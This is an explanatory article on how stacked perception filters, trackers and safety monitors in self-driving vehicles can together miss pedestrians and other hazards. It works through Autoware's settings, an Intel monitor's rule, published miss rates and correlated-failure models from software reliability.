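# Gaps between stacked perception safety filters in self-driving vehicles

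## What are perception safety filters, and why are several stacked?

A self-driving vehicle senses the road with cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Much of what these sensors detect is irrelevant to driving, such as the road surface, leaves, rain, reflections and the fronts of buildings. Software has to discard this many times a second and keep the few things the vehicle might hit.

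A *perception filter* is any step that keeps, discards or downgrades sensor data or detected objects before the vehicle acts on them. The *stack* is the set of filters and monitors that an object must pass before the vehicle reacts to it. Every filter is sometimes wrong. Together, filters can remove a person who is slightly too faint for one and slightly too slow for another from the vehicle's model of the road, even when every component works as designed.

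Robotaxi companies tend to describe their pipelines only in outline. The pipeline of Autoware, an open-source driving system, is documented down to the default settings, most fully in *Perception component reference implementation design*. That makes Autoware a good example for following an object through a pipeline. Users can change the default settings, and other vehicles have different ones.

### One pedestrian, step by step

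Suppose a person in a dark coat is walking across an unlit road, 60 metres ahead of the vehicle.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures precise three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog or dust. Darkness weakens the camera image of this pedestrian. Lidar emits its own light, but few of its pulses hit a person at 60 metres. Radar measures speed well along its line of sight but poorly sideways, as Autoware's *Radar faraway dynamic objects detection with radar objects* explains, and a person crossing the road moves almost entirely sideways.

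The first filters remove raw lidar points. A scan holds about 300,000 of them, according to *Towards Multi-Object Detection and Tracking in Urban Scenario under Uncertainties* (2018), and a large part lie on the ground, where they are no use for tracking. Autoware filters out the ground and, for one of its detectors, also removes points that match a stored map, since these come from structures already known, such as walls. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, the documentation of Baidu's open-source system, describes a filter that removes points outside the mapped roads and junctions. The racing car in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) has a further filter against dust, reflections and sensor defects. Some Autoware set-ups remove clusters of weak returns because raindrops produce them, but this could also remove points from a dark coat,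 which reflects little laser light. Together, these filters probably keep most of a pedestrian's points but remove some around the shoes, which are close enough to the road to be mistaken for ground.

Detectors then turn points into objects. Autoware's default learned detector, CenterPoint, divides the surroundings into cells 0.32 metres wide, so a person is perhaps two cells wide. An optional model for nearby pedestrians and cyclists has cells half that width but reaches only 51 metres to the front. CenterPoint gives each candidate object a confidence score and discards those below 0.35; one of the camera-only detectors uses 0.2. Without some threshold, the vehicle would brake for shrubs and signposts. But the score is unreliable, because, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out, a neural network can be wrong with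 high confidence. A second Autoware detector runs alongside CenterPoint. It groups neighbouring points into clusters, whatever they look like, then drops the clusters that lie off the mapped lanes.

Radar is an optional extra source, and it contributes nothing for this pedestrian. The radar channel is meant for distant traffic. It keeps a pedestrian only if they are at least 80 metres away and moving at 5.5 metres per second or more (roughly 20 km/h), which is faster than anyone walks. Autoware justifies the minimum speed by the many false returns among static objects, such as reflections from the ground, and the minimum distance by the ghost objects that some radars report at close range.

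Two detectors may now be reporting the same person. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* matches detections by distance, size and overlap, and links them over time into a *track*, a record of an object's speed and path. If two tracks of known class overlap by more than a tenth of their combined area, the software deletes the younger one so that one person does not appear as two.

A single detection might be noise, so the tracker waits for more. MathWorks' *Joint Probabilistic Data Association Multi Object Tracker* describes the usual scheme, in which a track starts as tentative, becomes confirmed once it has enough detections, and is deleted if detections stop. Autoware by default withholds tentative tracks from the rest of the software. An earlier build of Autoware required three measurements of a pedestrian before it treated the track as confident. At ten scans a second, a common lidar rate,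 three measurements span at least a fifth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres. A pedestrian who is detected only in occasional scans takes longer to confirm.

Each object also has a class, such as pedestrian or car, and later steps apply different rules to different classes. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, an emergency brake might stop the car for a pedestrian but slow it only slightly for a moving vehicle. Some software also filters by speed. The software in *One Stack to Rule them All* (2024) drops every object below a threshold speed from its list of tracked objects, because a separate map already holds stationary obstacles. If a pedestrian stops moving, the car must then rely on that map to avoid them.

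Even a perfectly tracked person may not matter to the vehicle, for instance if they are walking away on the far pavement. The Autoware module that plans stops for obstacles therefore checks the object's type and its sideways distance from the planned path. For objects that cross the path, it compares when the vehicle and the object would each reach the point where they could collide. *Safety zones*, the regions in which an obstacle could endanger the vehicle, are usually made larger than necessary so that they leave nothing out. Oversized zones make the perception software handle more objects, so *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition* proposes a way to shrink them.

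The braking decision that follows has its own filter. The same module calculates how hard the vehicle would have to brake and cancels the stop if the result exceeds a set limit, because its designers did not build it for emergency braking. If the tracker confirms a pedestrian too late, this module will therefore not stop the vehicle, and some other part of the vehicle has to react.

One candidate is the *safety monitor*, a separate component that checks the *primary system* (the main perception and driving software) during driving and can trigger a safe response. Ferreira and colleagues found it in the literature under other names, including safety kernel, safety bag and emergency layer. Traditional monitors check the vehicle's decisions but assume its perception is correct, so they could approve a smooth, lawful path through a pedestrian whom the perception software did not report. Waymo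 has an onboard validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, but does not specify in its post whether that layer perceives the road independently.

Other monitors check perception itself. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, describe a monitor that divides the area around the vehicle into a grid, marks the cells where lidar finds an obstacle, and flags occupied cells that no reported object covers. They acknowledge that a monitor simpler than the primary system can detect only some of that system's errors. *Coverage* is the share of the primary system's dangerous failures that the monitor catches in time.

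### Misses, false alarms and needless braking

A *miss*, or false negative, is a real hazard that a filter or the stack fails to report. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a reported hazard that is not there or does not matter. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *HALO* (2025) describes this trade-off in the safety architecture of another autonomous racing car. If the detection threshold is too low, the car perceives obstacles that do not exist, usually because ground points have passed through the ground filter. If the threshold is too high, the car may not perceive another car on the track. An intermediate threshold makes both errors rarer but rules out neither. Autoware's radar documentation describes the same trade-off in noise removal. Stronger removal makes wanted objects disappear, while weaker removal leaves the vehicle unable to set off because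 there always seems to be something in front of it.

False alarms can be dangerous, because a vehicle that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that Zoox robotaxis had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries, in a fleet of only 258 vehicles. Zoox issued a recall, stating that its software may have braked "unnecessarily hard". Buerkle and colleagues treat false positives as a matter of comfort rather than safety, which is hard to reconcile with these collisions.

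NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reported a similar finding about the robotaxi company Cruise, with ten crashes, four of them involving injuries. The agency also counted 7,632 hard-braking events but did not assess whether the braking was appropriate, so the count doesn't show how often Cruise vehicles braked for no reason. Needless braking can also begin without a phantom object. Cruise's recall also cited wrong predictions about road users following close behind.

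Ordinary vehicles with automatic emergency braking have the same problem. NHTSA gathered 347 reports, including 24 crashes, in an investigation of Daimler trucks that may have braked for misidentified objects. After four rear-end collisions, Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 cars over a camera software fault that could apply the brakes too early (Fox Business, *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking*).

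So designers have good reason to add filters, such as a minimum number of lidar points per object, one more scan before confirming an object, or a check against the map. Each filter removes some false alarms but also gives the stack another way to miss a person.

### Series and parallel

How many objects a stack loses depends on how its filters connect. With filters in *series*, the vehicle reacts to an object only if every filter keeps it, whereas with channels in *parallel*, it reacts if any one channel reports the object.

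If the filters err independently and *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ are their chances of keeping a real hazard, a series keeps it with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. Five filters in series that each keep 99% of hazards therefore keep about 95% together. Parallel channels miss a hazard only if all of them miss it, which has probability (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ), or one in ten thousand for two channels that each keep 99%. Filters in series reduce false alarms, while parallel channels add theirs together. Independence is a large assumption, and it is probably wrong when several filters process the same person in a dark coat.

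Autoware uses filters both in series and in parallel. In series, its *obstacle pointcloud based validator* takes objects that a detector has already found and deletes those with too few lidar points, treating them as probable false detections. A user's bug report describes the validator deleting real traffic cones, which CenterPoint had detected only intermittently. In parallel, for certain areas marked on the map, Autoware stops the vehicle if either the raw point cloud or the list of classified objects shows an obstacle.

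Two channels can also check each other. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) built a monitor for a model car to check that its camera and lidar report consistent objects in a region around it. The monitor can flag a disagreement if only one sensor detects a pedestrian, but there is no disagreement to flag if both miss the pedestrian.

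Most stacks mix these arrangements, and channels that look parallel often share an earlier filter. Autoware's emergency brake works from the point cloud, so the detector's 0.35 threshold cannot affect it. But *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, a copy of its documentation, states that the brake may not react to obstacles close to the ground, depending on earlier processing. Buerkle and colleagues' lidar grid also leaves out ground points.

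Filters are harder to identify in newer systems. Waymo has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one that performs *sensor fusion*, combining camera, lidar and radar data into one estimate of what is around the vehicle. Some competitors rely on a single "end-to-end" network, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Such a network may have no threshold like 0.35 written in a settings file, but it still has a boundary between the pedestrians it reacts to and those it doesn't.

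### Boundaries and gaps

A filter's *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which its output changes from keep to discard. For CenterPoint's threshold, the boundary is every scan in which a candidate scores exactly 0.35. Wearing a lighter coat or being a few metres closer can move a pedestrian's score from one side of 0.35 to the other.

A *gap* is a set of real hazards that the whole stack fails to act on because they fall on the wrong side of several filters' boundaries, or between them. In an invented example, the pedestrian scores 0.36 in one scan, 0.33 in the next two and then 0.36 again, so the track takes longer to confirm. By the time it is confirmed, stopping would take harder braking than the planner allows, so the planner cancels the stop. The emergency brake could still help, but its designers assumed speeds of about 15 km/h. No component has failed in this sequence, and no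 single setting looks dangerous.

The safety standard ISO 21448 has two terms that describe such cases. A *functional insufficiency* is a design limitation that causes danger even though nothing has failed, such as a detector's weak response to dark clothing. A *triggering condition* is the situation on the road in which that limitation leads to dangerous behaviour, in this example a person in a dark coat on an unlit road.

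Gaps between stacked filters have no settled name. Engineers study parts of the problem as common-cause failure (one cause that defeats several components at once), fusion error (mistakes in combining data from sensors that may each have been right), and monitor coverage. Much of that work concerns one component or one pair, so engineers often have to infer what it implies for a whole stack.

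## How does a gap form where filters meet?

A gap is easiest to locate when a developer publishes the exact rule for combining several filters, but few developers do. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule for a safety monitor from Intel Labs, including all its thresholds. The rule is short enough to work through by hand.

The monitor builds on the lidar grid that Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues described in 2021, which flags obstacles missing from the primary system's object list. Three filters score every lidar point to determine whether it belongs to an obstacle and should enter the grid. If the filters' combined rule removes all of a pedestrian's points, the grid has no occupied cell there, so the monitor can't flag the pedestrian as missing.

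### Three scores, four ways to keep a point

Each score runs from 0 to 1.

The software calculates the height score, *P*ₒ, from geometry alone. It follows the lidar points upwards from the lowest and counts them as road while the slope between neighbours stays below about 5 degrees. Points on the road score 0, and so do points high enough for the vehicle to drive under, such as those on branches and bridges. Points clearly above the road but too low to drive under score 1. For points only slightly above the road, the score depends on how steeply the surface rises.

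The lidar network score, *P*ₙ, comes from a neural network that divides the surroundings into cells 0.32 metres wide and estimates whether an object occupies each one. Each point is given the score of the cell it falls in.

The camera score, *P*ₛ, comes from semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image with a class such as car, road or sky. The software projects the lidar point onto the image, and nearby pixels add to the score if their class is relevant. The pixel the point lands on adds 0.5, each of its four direct neighbours adds 0.1, and each of its four diagonal neighbours adds 0.025.

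The monitor keeps a point if at least one of these conditions holds:

- *P*ₒ > 0.9
- *P*ₒ > 0.5 and *P*ₛ > 0.7 and *P*ₙ > 0.2
- *P*ₒ > 0.5 and *P*ₙ > 0.6
- *P*ₒ > 0.5 and *P*ₛ > 0.9

It discards all other points. The condition *P*ₒ > 0.9 implements the paper's "overlook prevention", because neither network can remove a point that meets it.

The following two points are illustrations computed from the rule. Buerkle and colleagues did not observe these failures.

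Suppose a point has *P*ₒ = 0.89, *P*ₛ = 0.70 and *P*ₙ = 0.59. At face value, each filter rates an obstacle as more likely than not, but the monitor discards the point because none of the scores is above its threshold (0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 respectively). The monitor would keep a point with *P*ₒ = 0.51, *P*ₛ = 0 and *P*ₙ = 0.61, which has much weaker height evidence and no camera evidence. This happens because the rule compares each score with a fixed threshold instead of adding the scores up.

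*P*ₙ overstates the chance that a cell is occupied. Empty cells outnumbered occupied ones by about fifty to one in the training data, so occupied cells were given fifty times the weight, which pushes the network's scores well above the true frequencies. In an ideally trained network of this kind, a score of 0.59 would correspond to a real chance of only about 3%. The thresholds are therefore tuned settings and should not be read as probabilities.

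Suppose *P*ₒ is exactly 0.50 and both other scores are 1. This means the lidar network has maximum confidence, and the camera network assigns a relevant class to the pixel and all eight of its neighbours. The monitor still discards the point, because every condition requires *P*ₒ to be above 0.5. High network scores can keep a doubtful point from being discarded only if the height filter already rates it as more likely than not to be an obstacle.

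Intermediate height scores belong to things close to the ground. The paper's images show lower scores on the bottoms of cars than on their bodies. A standing adult would have many points at chest height with *P*ₒ = 1, so losing the points around the ankles would do no harm. The rule's gap is more plausible for something entirely low, such as a person lying on the road or debris, although the paper includes no separate test of such cases.

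### What the test of the rule found

Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor in 2022 on the Lyft dataset, a public collection of labelled driving recordings. They included only the 3,046 labelled objects on the road within 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side, a zone meant to hold everything that could soon endanger the vehicle. They counted an object as found if any occupied grid cell touched its labelled outline. For comparison, they ran PointPillars, a well-known lidar detector, at five confidence thresholds.

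| Configuration | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor, *P*ₒ > 0.5 alone | 4 | 539 |
| Monitor, *P*ₒ > 0.9 alone | 15 | 41 |
| Monitor, height and lidar network | 9 | 41 |
| Monitor, full rule | 4 | 59 |
| PointPillars, threshold 0.1 | 18 | 224 |
| PointPillars, threshold 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
| PointPillars, threshold 0.3 | 34 | 45 |
| PointPillars, threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| PointPillars, threshold 0.8 | 542 | 0 |

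In one scene, raising the PointPillars threshold by 0.1 made the detector miss a truck directly in front of the vehicle. At 0.3 it also missed a cyclist in plain view. With the monitor added, only 4 misses remained at each threshold, and false alarms fell as the threshold rose, from 179 to 124, 85, 62 and 58.

Every point that the full rule keeps has *P*ₒ above 0.5, so the full rule cannot find an object that the setting "*P*ₒ > 0.5 alone" misses. The table shows that both miss four objects, so they must miss the same four. The rule therefore has a gap between 0.5 and 0.9, but no whole object in this test fell into it.

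That is only partly reassuring. The test frames were about 5% of each scene, and the networks were trained on other frames from the same scenes, so they had already learned from nearly identical views. Low, unusual objects are also the least likely to appear in a sample of ordinary traffic.

The paper argues that the four remaining misses were harmless. All four were heavily hidden vehicles with at least one other car between them and the test vehicle, and the monitor had detected that nearer car. The stated goal was to find the closest object in each lane, and by that standard the monitor succeeded. The argument is reasonable for a single moment but weaker over several seconds, because the nearer car may change lanes and expose a stopped one it was hiding, which the monitor must then detect in time.

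Newer detectors still miss road users. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, ran CenterPoint, the type of detector that Autoware uses by default, on 6,019 lidar frames from the nuScenes dataset. They checked a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. In 15.25% of frames, at least one labelled road user in the corridor had no matching detection within 3 metres, even with a score threshold of only 0.1. In some of these cases, CenterPoint detected the road user but in the wrong place. The percentage is a share of frames, so it is not comparable with the Lyft figures, which are based on objects.

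The planner receives no sign of these misses. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to recognise failing frames from the detector's internal activity. Catching half of the failing frames meant raising false alarms on 24% of the good ones, and catching 95% raised that rate to 76%. A vehicle could hardly brake that often, so its designers would have to set a higher alarm threshold and accept that the monitor will not flag many of the detector's misses.

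### Losses in series

A stack of filters can lose many hazards even when each filter performs well. If five independent filters each keep 99% of the hazards they receive, the stack loses 4.9% of all hazards, or about one in twenty, while the team behind each filter could report a loss of only 1%.

This arithmetic is unreliable because real filters often miss the same objects. It can also fail because one filter changes what the next one receives. *SAFERad* (Brühl, Glönkler and colleagues, 2025) measured this second effect on real radar recordings. The conventional pipeline in the study first removes radar points with weak reflections, because many of them are noise. It then groups neighbouring points into objects, requiring at least four points per group.

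The recordings contained hardly any dangerous scenes, so the researchers redrew the vehicle's planned path so that it led towards real pedestrians and cyclists. They followed about 187,000 radar points from these people through both filters, at four settings of the reflection threshold. The threshold is in decibels relative to one square metre, and the researchers cite pedestrian measurements as low as −17 on this scale.

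| Threshold (dBm²) | Removed as too weak | Kept, but not grouped | Grouped into an object | Share of kept points lost in grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 98,530 | 27,651 | 60,165 | 31% |
| −10 | 146,314 | 27,040 | 13,039 | 67% |
| −5 | 176,752 | 8,930 | 783 | 92% |
| 0 | 185,203 | 1,085 | 77 | 93% |

The last column, calculated from their counts, shows that the grouping step's loss rate triples as the reflection filter becomes stricter, even though the grouping step has the same settings in every row. The reflection filter thins out the points on a person until too few neighbours remain to form a group. An engineer who measured the grouping step on unfiltered data would get a loss rate that does not hold in the vehicle.

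Relaxing the reflection filter moves some failures to the grouping step. When Brühl and colleagues suspended the filter around points in the vehicle's path, many more points were grouped, but at the strict settings the number of ungrouped points also rose. Radar points from people who had very few of them now passed the reflection filter but were not grouped.

These figures measure lost points, and a person can lose many points in many scans and still be detected. The thresholds were also fairly aggressive, chosen for parking manoeuvres at up to 30 km/h. The figures show how the two filters interact, but not how often cars fail to detect people.

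*SimpleTrack* (2021) breaks down missed vehicles by stage in a chain that runs from detector to tracker. On the Waymo Open Dataset, its tracker failed to report 33.4% of labelled vehicles. The detector accounted for 21.5 percentage points and later steps for the other 11.9, so the detector had found more than a third of the missed vehicles. Of those 11.9 points, 4.3 came from duplicate removal and a score threshold applied before tracking. The other 7.6 came from rules for starting and reporting tracks, mostly because the tracker withheld objects whose current detection score was low. These figures cover all labelled vehicles, including those that posed no danger.

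### Tracks that start late

The requirement that a vehicle appear in two frames before its track counts caused only half a percentage point of those losses. The average loss from this kind of rule is small because most vehicles stay in view for a long time, but the losses fall mainly on objects that appear suddenly or that the detector finds only now and then.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a common version, *M/N logic*, which confirms a track only after M detections in the last N frames. Take three detections in five frames. If the detector finds the object in each frame with probability *p*, and the frames are independent, the chance of confirmation within the first five frames is

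10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

A clearly visible pedestrian with a detection probability of *p* = 0.9 has a 99.1% chance of being confirmed. For a pedestrian near the detector's decision boundary, with *p* = 0.3, the chance is 16.3%. A threefold drop in the probability of detection therefore reduces the probability of confirmation about sixfold.

The tracker can still confirm an object after the first five frames, so the practical effect is delay. Under the same assumptions, confirmation takes an average of 3.3 frames at *p* = 0.9 and 18.4 at *p* = 0.3. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers less than 5 metres in 3.3 frames and more than 25 metres in 18.4.

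Frames are not independent. A detector that misses a person in one frame, perhaps because of a dark coat, will probably miss them in the next. Misses therefore come in runs, and the delays vary more than the averages suggest. Some pedestrians get a track at once, while others go without one for several seconds.

Other trackers have stricter rules. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) requires five matched detections and a track age of at least half a second. *CORT* (2024) requires an unbroken run of detections and uses five frames in its worked example. If detections are independent across frames, an object is detected in all five frames of a given run 59% of the time at *p* = 0.9 and 0.24% at *p* = 0.3. Like Autoware's tracker, the one in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) outputs only confirmed tracks.

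Trackers also drop objects after repeated missed detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case with a stopped car ahead. The tracker maintains the car's track through eight consecutive missed detections and drops it at the ninth. Five further misses lead to a crash. For most of this sequence, the tracker compensates for the failing detector so well that nothing prompts the vehicle to slow down, and little distance is left when the track disappears.

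If a lost object reappears, the system may treat it as new. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a car ahead that briefly vanished from perception. When it returned, the braking controller treated it as a new object and braked late. They injected these disappearances to imitate an attack, so the simulation shows the effect of a lost track but not how often tracks are lost.

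### Class changes

An object can also lose its track even though the detector finds it in every frame. Many trackers match a new detection to an existing track only if both have the same class. In *CORT*'s example, a detector labels a car as a bus for three frames. The car's track receives no detections and continues on predicted positions, while the "bus" gets a new tentative track. *QDTrack* (2022) reports a real case in which the label changed from "rider" to "pedestrian" when something hid the bicycle, and the match failed.

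An established track usually survives a few such frames, but a tentative one may not. For example, a detector might label someone on a kick scooter as a pedestrian for two frames, a cyclist for two frames, then a pedestrian again. A tracker that requires three consecutive detections of one class would not confirm this person, even though the detector found them in every frame. *QDTrack* found wrong classes to be a less frequent problem than unreliable confidence scores, but they can matter a great deal in a single encounter. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the Uber test vehicle in the fatal Tempe crash discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed.

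### Seams between fields of view

The views of cameras around a vehicle overlap slightly at their edges. A pedestrian standing there may appear as half a body in each of two images. If each camera's detector scores its half at 0.3 and the threshold is 0.35, both detectors discard their half, even though the two images together show the whole person.

*DETR3D* (2021) counted 18,147 labelled objects where camera views overlap, 9.7% of those in its validation set. For these objects, a detector that processes each camera separately reached an average precision of 0.229, while one that processes all cameras together reached 0.268, where 1 would be perfect. The two detectors also differ in other ways, so separate processing may not explain the whole difference. *Graph-DETR3D* (2022) made a more direct comparison by testing the same detectors inside and outside the overlaps. It found accuracy about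 10% lower, in relative terms, for objects that straddle two images. Both results concern camera-only detectors that are now several years old. Lidar could cover the same overlaps, provided that its own filters keep the object.

The places where filters meet also move with the vehicle. *Optimal Trajectory Planning with Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering* (2025) notes that the sides of a turning vehicle can sweep into areas that its sensors have not checked. It adds that when the vehicle or an obstacle is moving, the sensors may not have time to distinguish a sudden detection from background noise. When someone emerges from a blind spot beside a turning car, the perception system has therefore had no chance to build a track of that person, who is close enough that it needs one immediately.

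### Objects that fit no class

Detectors are trained to recognise a fixed list of object classes. A mattress on a motorway may resemble none of them, so every class score stays low and the detector discards it. A filter that ignores class, such as the height filter in the Intel monitor, may still keep it. But a later planning step that stops the vehicle only for listed types of object could then discard the mattress.

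Tests often have the same limitation as the detectors. Yatbaz and colleagues found a miss in 15.25% of frames, but they counted only eight classes of road user, so a mattress that CenterPoint ignored would not count as a miss. Buerkle and colleagues point out that some of the false alarms in their test may have been real objects that nobody had labelled. Missing labels can distort the tuning of a filter, because a filter that keeps an unlabelled obstacle gets a worse score. An engineer who adjusts thresholds to reduce false alarms will then tend to choose settings that remove the obstacle.

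Better test data is beginning to appear. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) provides labelled lidar recordings of unusual objects placed on real roads, because most earlier collections of such objects contained only camera images.

### Filters that rely on each other

The designers of one filter often justify its weaknesses by pointing to another component. *CORT* recommends a higher detection threshold to suppress unstable classes. It acknowledges that this causes more misses but argues that the tracker can compensate once a track is established. That is correct, but a new object gets a track only after an unbroken run of detections, which the higher threshold makes less likely. If the change lowered the chance of detection per frame from 90% to 60%, the chance of five detections in a row would fall from 59% to 8%.

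According to Ganiuly and colleagues, designers of braking controllers similarly expect perception errors to be rare, brief and largely unrelated from one moment to the next. To prevent braking for objects that aren't there, the researchers tried making the controller wait until a detection had persisted for a short time. That delay may be sensible on its own, as may a tracker's wait to confirm a detection, but in a stack with both, the two delays would add up.

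The Intel monitor also relies on an explicit assumption of this kind, that lidar can reach every relevant object. It leaves hidden objects to "different means". Suppose a child stands behind a parked van. No lidar pulse reaches the child, so the monitor's grid is empty there and the monitor raises no alarm. If the planner treats an empty cell as free road and does not slow down for the van, no part of the stack accounts for the child until they step out.

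## Why do filters that look independent miss the same things?

Multiplying two filters' miss rates gives the rate at which both miss only if the filters err independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the other's chance of missing. Filters can fail this condition even when they use different sensors and come from different teams. The explanation comes from software engineering in the 1980s, when builders of aircraft and railway signals began running several separately written programs in parallel, hoping that no two would contain the same mistake.

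### Easy and hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, imagined a population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. For each input *x*, some proportion *θ*(*x*) of these programs fails. Later authors call this proportion the *difficulty* of the input. If two programmers work without any contact, the chance that both their programs fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

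*P*(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If one program fails on an input, that input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Assuming independence leaves out the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. In practice, the programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, even though no developer copied another's mistakes.

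Eckhardt and Lee wrote about programs, so applying their result to perception filters is an inference, but the algebra is the same. Take the input to be an encounter with a real hazard and the difficulty to be the chance that a filter misses it. Suppose that 99% of encounters are easy, with a miss rate of 0.001, that 1% are hard, with a miss rate of 0.5, and that these figures hold for both of two filters. Each filter then has an average miss rate of

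0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599

Independence predicts that both miss with probability 0.00599², or about 0.000036. The true figure is

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

which is about 70 times higher. When one filter misses a hazard, the other misses it too 42% of the time.

Nearly all the joint misses come from the hard 1% of cases, so improving the filters on easy cases barely reduces them. Cutting the easy miss rate tenfold would lower each filter's own miss rate by 15% but leave the joint rate at 0.0025. Adding a third filter of the same kind would only halve the joint rate, whereas adding an independent one would cut it 167-fold.

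The true figure could be even worse, because the calculation assumes that the two filters' misses are independent within any one encounter. Two filters that process the same lidar scan also share its noise, which can cause both to miss the same thing.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions clearly failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). Majority votes among three versions were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average, although some trios did worse than some single programs. The versions' individual failure rates would not have been enough to calculate the size of that improvement.

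### Opposite weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the same inputs are hard for both programs. Littlewood and Miller removed this restriction in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) by letting the programs come from different development methods, each with its own difficulties. For two filters with average miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and difficulties *d*₁ and *d*₂, their result becomes

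*P*(both miss) = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + Cov(*d*₁, *d*₂)

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one filter tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then misses fewer cases than it would if the filters failed independently.

Suppose a camera filter has trouble in 1% of encounters because of darkness, while a lidar filter has trouble in a different 1% because of spray. Each misses half the hazards in its own hard cases and 0.001 of the rest. Their average miss rates are still 0.00599, but the probability that both miss is 0.000011, about a third of what independence predicts. If one further encounter in 10,000 is hard for both filters, such as a person in dark clothes on a wet night, the joint rate rises to 0.000036, about what independence predicts.

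An inaccurate filter can still be a good partner. If a crude filter misses 30% of hazards, at the same rate in easy and hard cases, pairing it with one of the original filters gives a joint miss rate of 0.18%. Pairing the two original filters gives 0.25%, even though each misses only 0.6% of hazards. The crude filter would be a worse partner than the second original filter if it missed more than about 42% of hazards.

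It is less certain whether real filters ever have negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues report a negative correlation in one data set, but it came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, and they call it rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

### What camera and lidar miss together

Camera and lidar could plausibly have opposite weaknesses, because a camera depends on ambient light and lidar emits its own. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes recordings and noted which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The table shows miss rates calculated from their results, and its last column is the product of the two detectors' miss rates.

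| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Distant objects are hard for both cameras and lidar to detect because they cover few pixels and reflect few laser pulses. But even within each distance band, both detectors miss the same object more often than they would if their errors were independent. Objects at the same distance still differ in size and in how much of them is hidden, and these differences affect both sensors.

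The sensors partly compensate for each other. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, because a small object can be clear in an image while returning hardly any laser points. Within 10 metres, adding the camera detector to the lidar detector cuts the share of missed objects from 15.6% to 5.2%, but the share would fall to 2.9% if the two detectors missed objects independently.

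These miss rates are much higher than a vehicle's would be, because the count includes distant and mostly hidden objects, there is no tracker to fill in missed frames, and a detection in the wrong place counts as a miss. Cao and colleagues found that better detectors lower the rates, but the differences between kinds of object persist. Their analysis leaves out radar, and it leaves out light and weather, the conditions in which camera and lidar should differ most.

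Networks that share a sensor probably miss more of the same things. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small image classifiers and measured the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Pairs trained on the same pictures had a correlation of just over 0.7. Giving the two networks different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference. Training them on separate pictures lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for handwritten letters and 0.65 for photographs.

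Among the letters on which the two networks were most confident, their errors had a correlation of 1.0, so whenever one network was wrong, the other was too. Agreement between two confident networks is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

Training can make networks' errors less correlated, but it can also make the networks less accurate. When Gottschalk and colleagues penalised shared errors heavily enough to bring the correlation below 0.3, average accuracy on the letters fell from 91% to about 72%. Varying the inputs worked better. Five networks that each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle had an average error correlation of about 0.25 without any penalty for shared errors. These are toy tasks, and the researchers note that the results do not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

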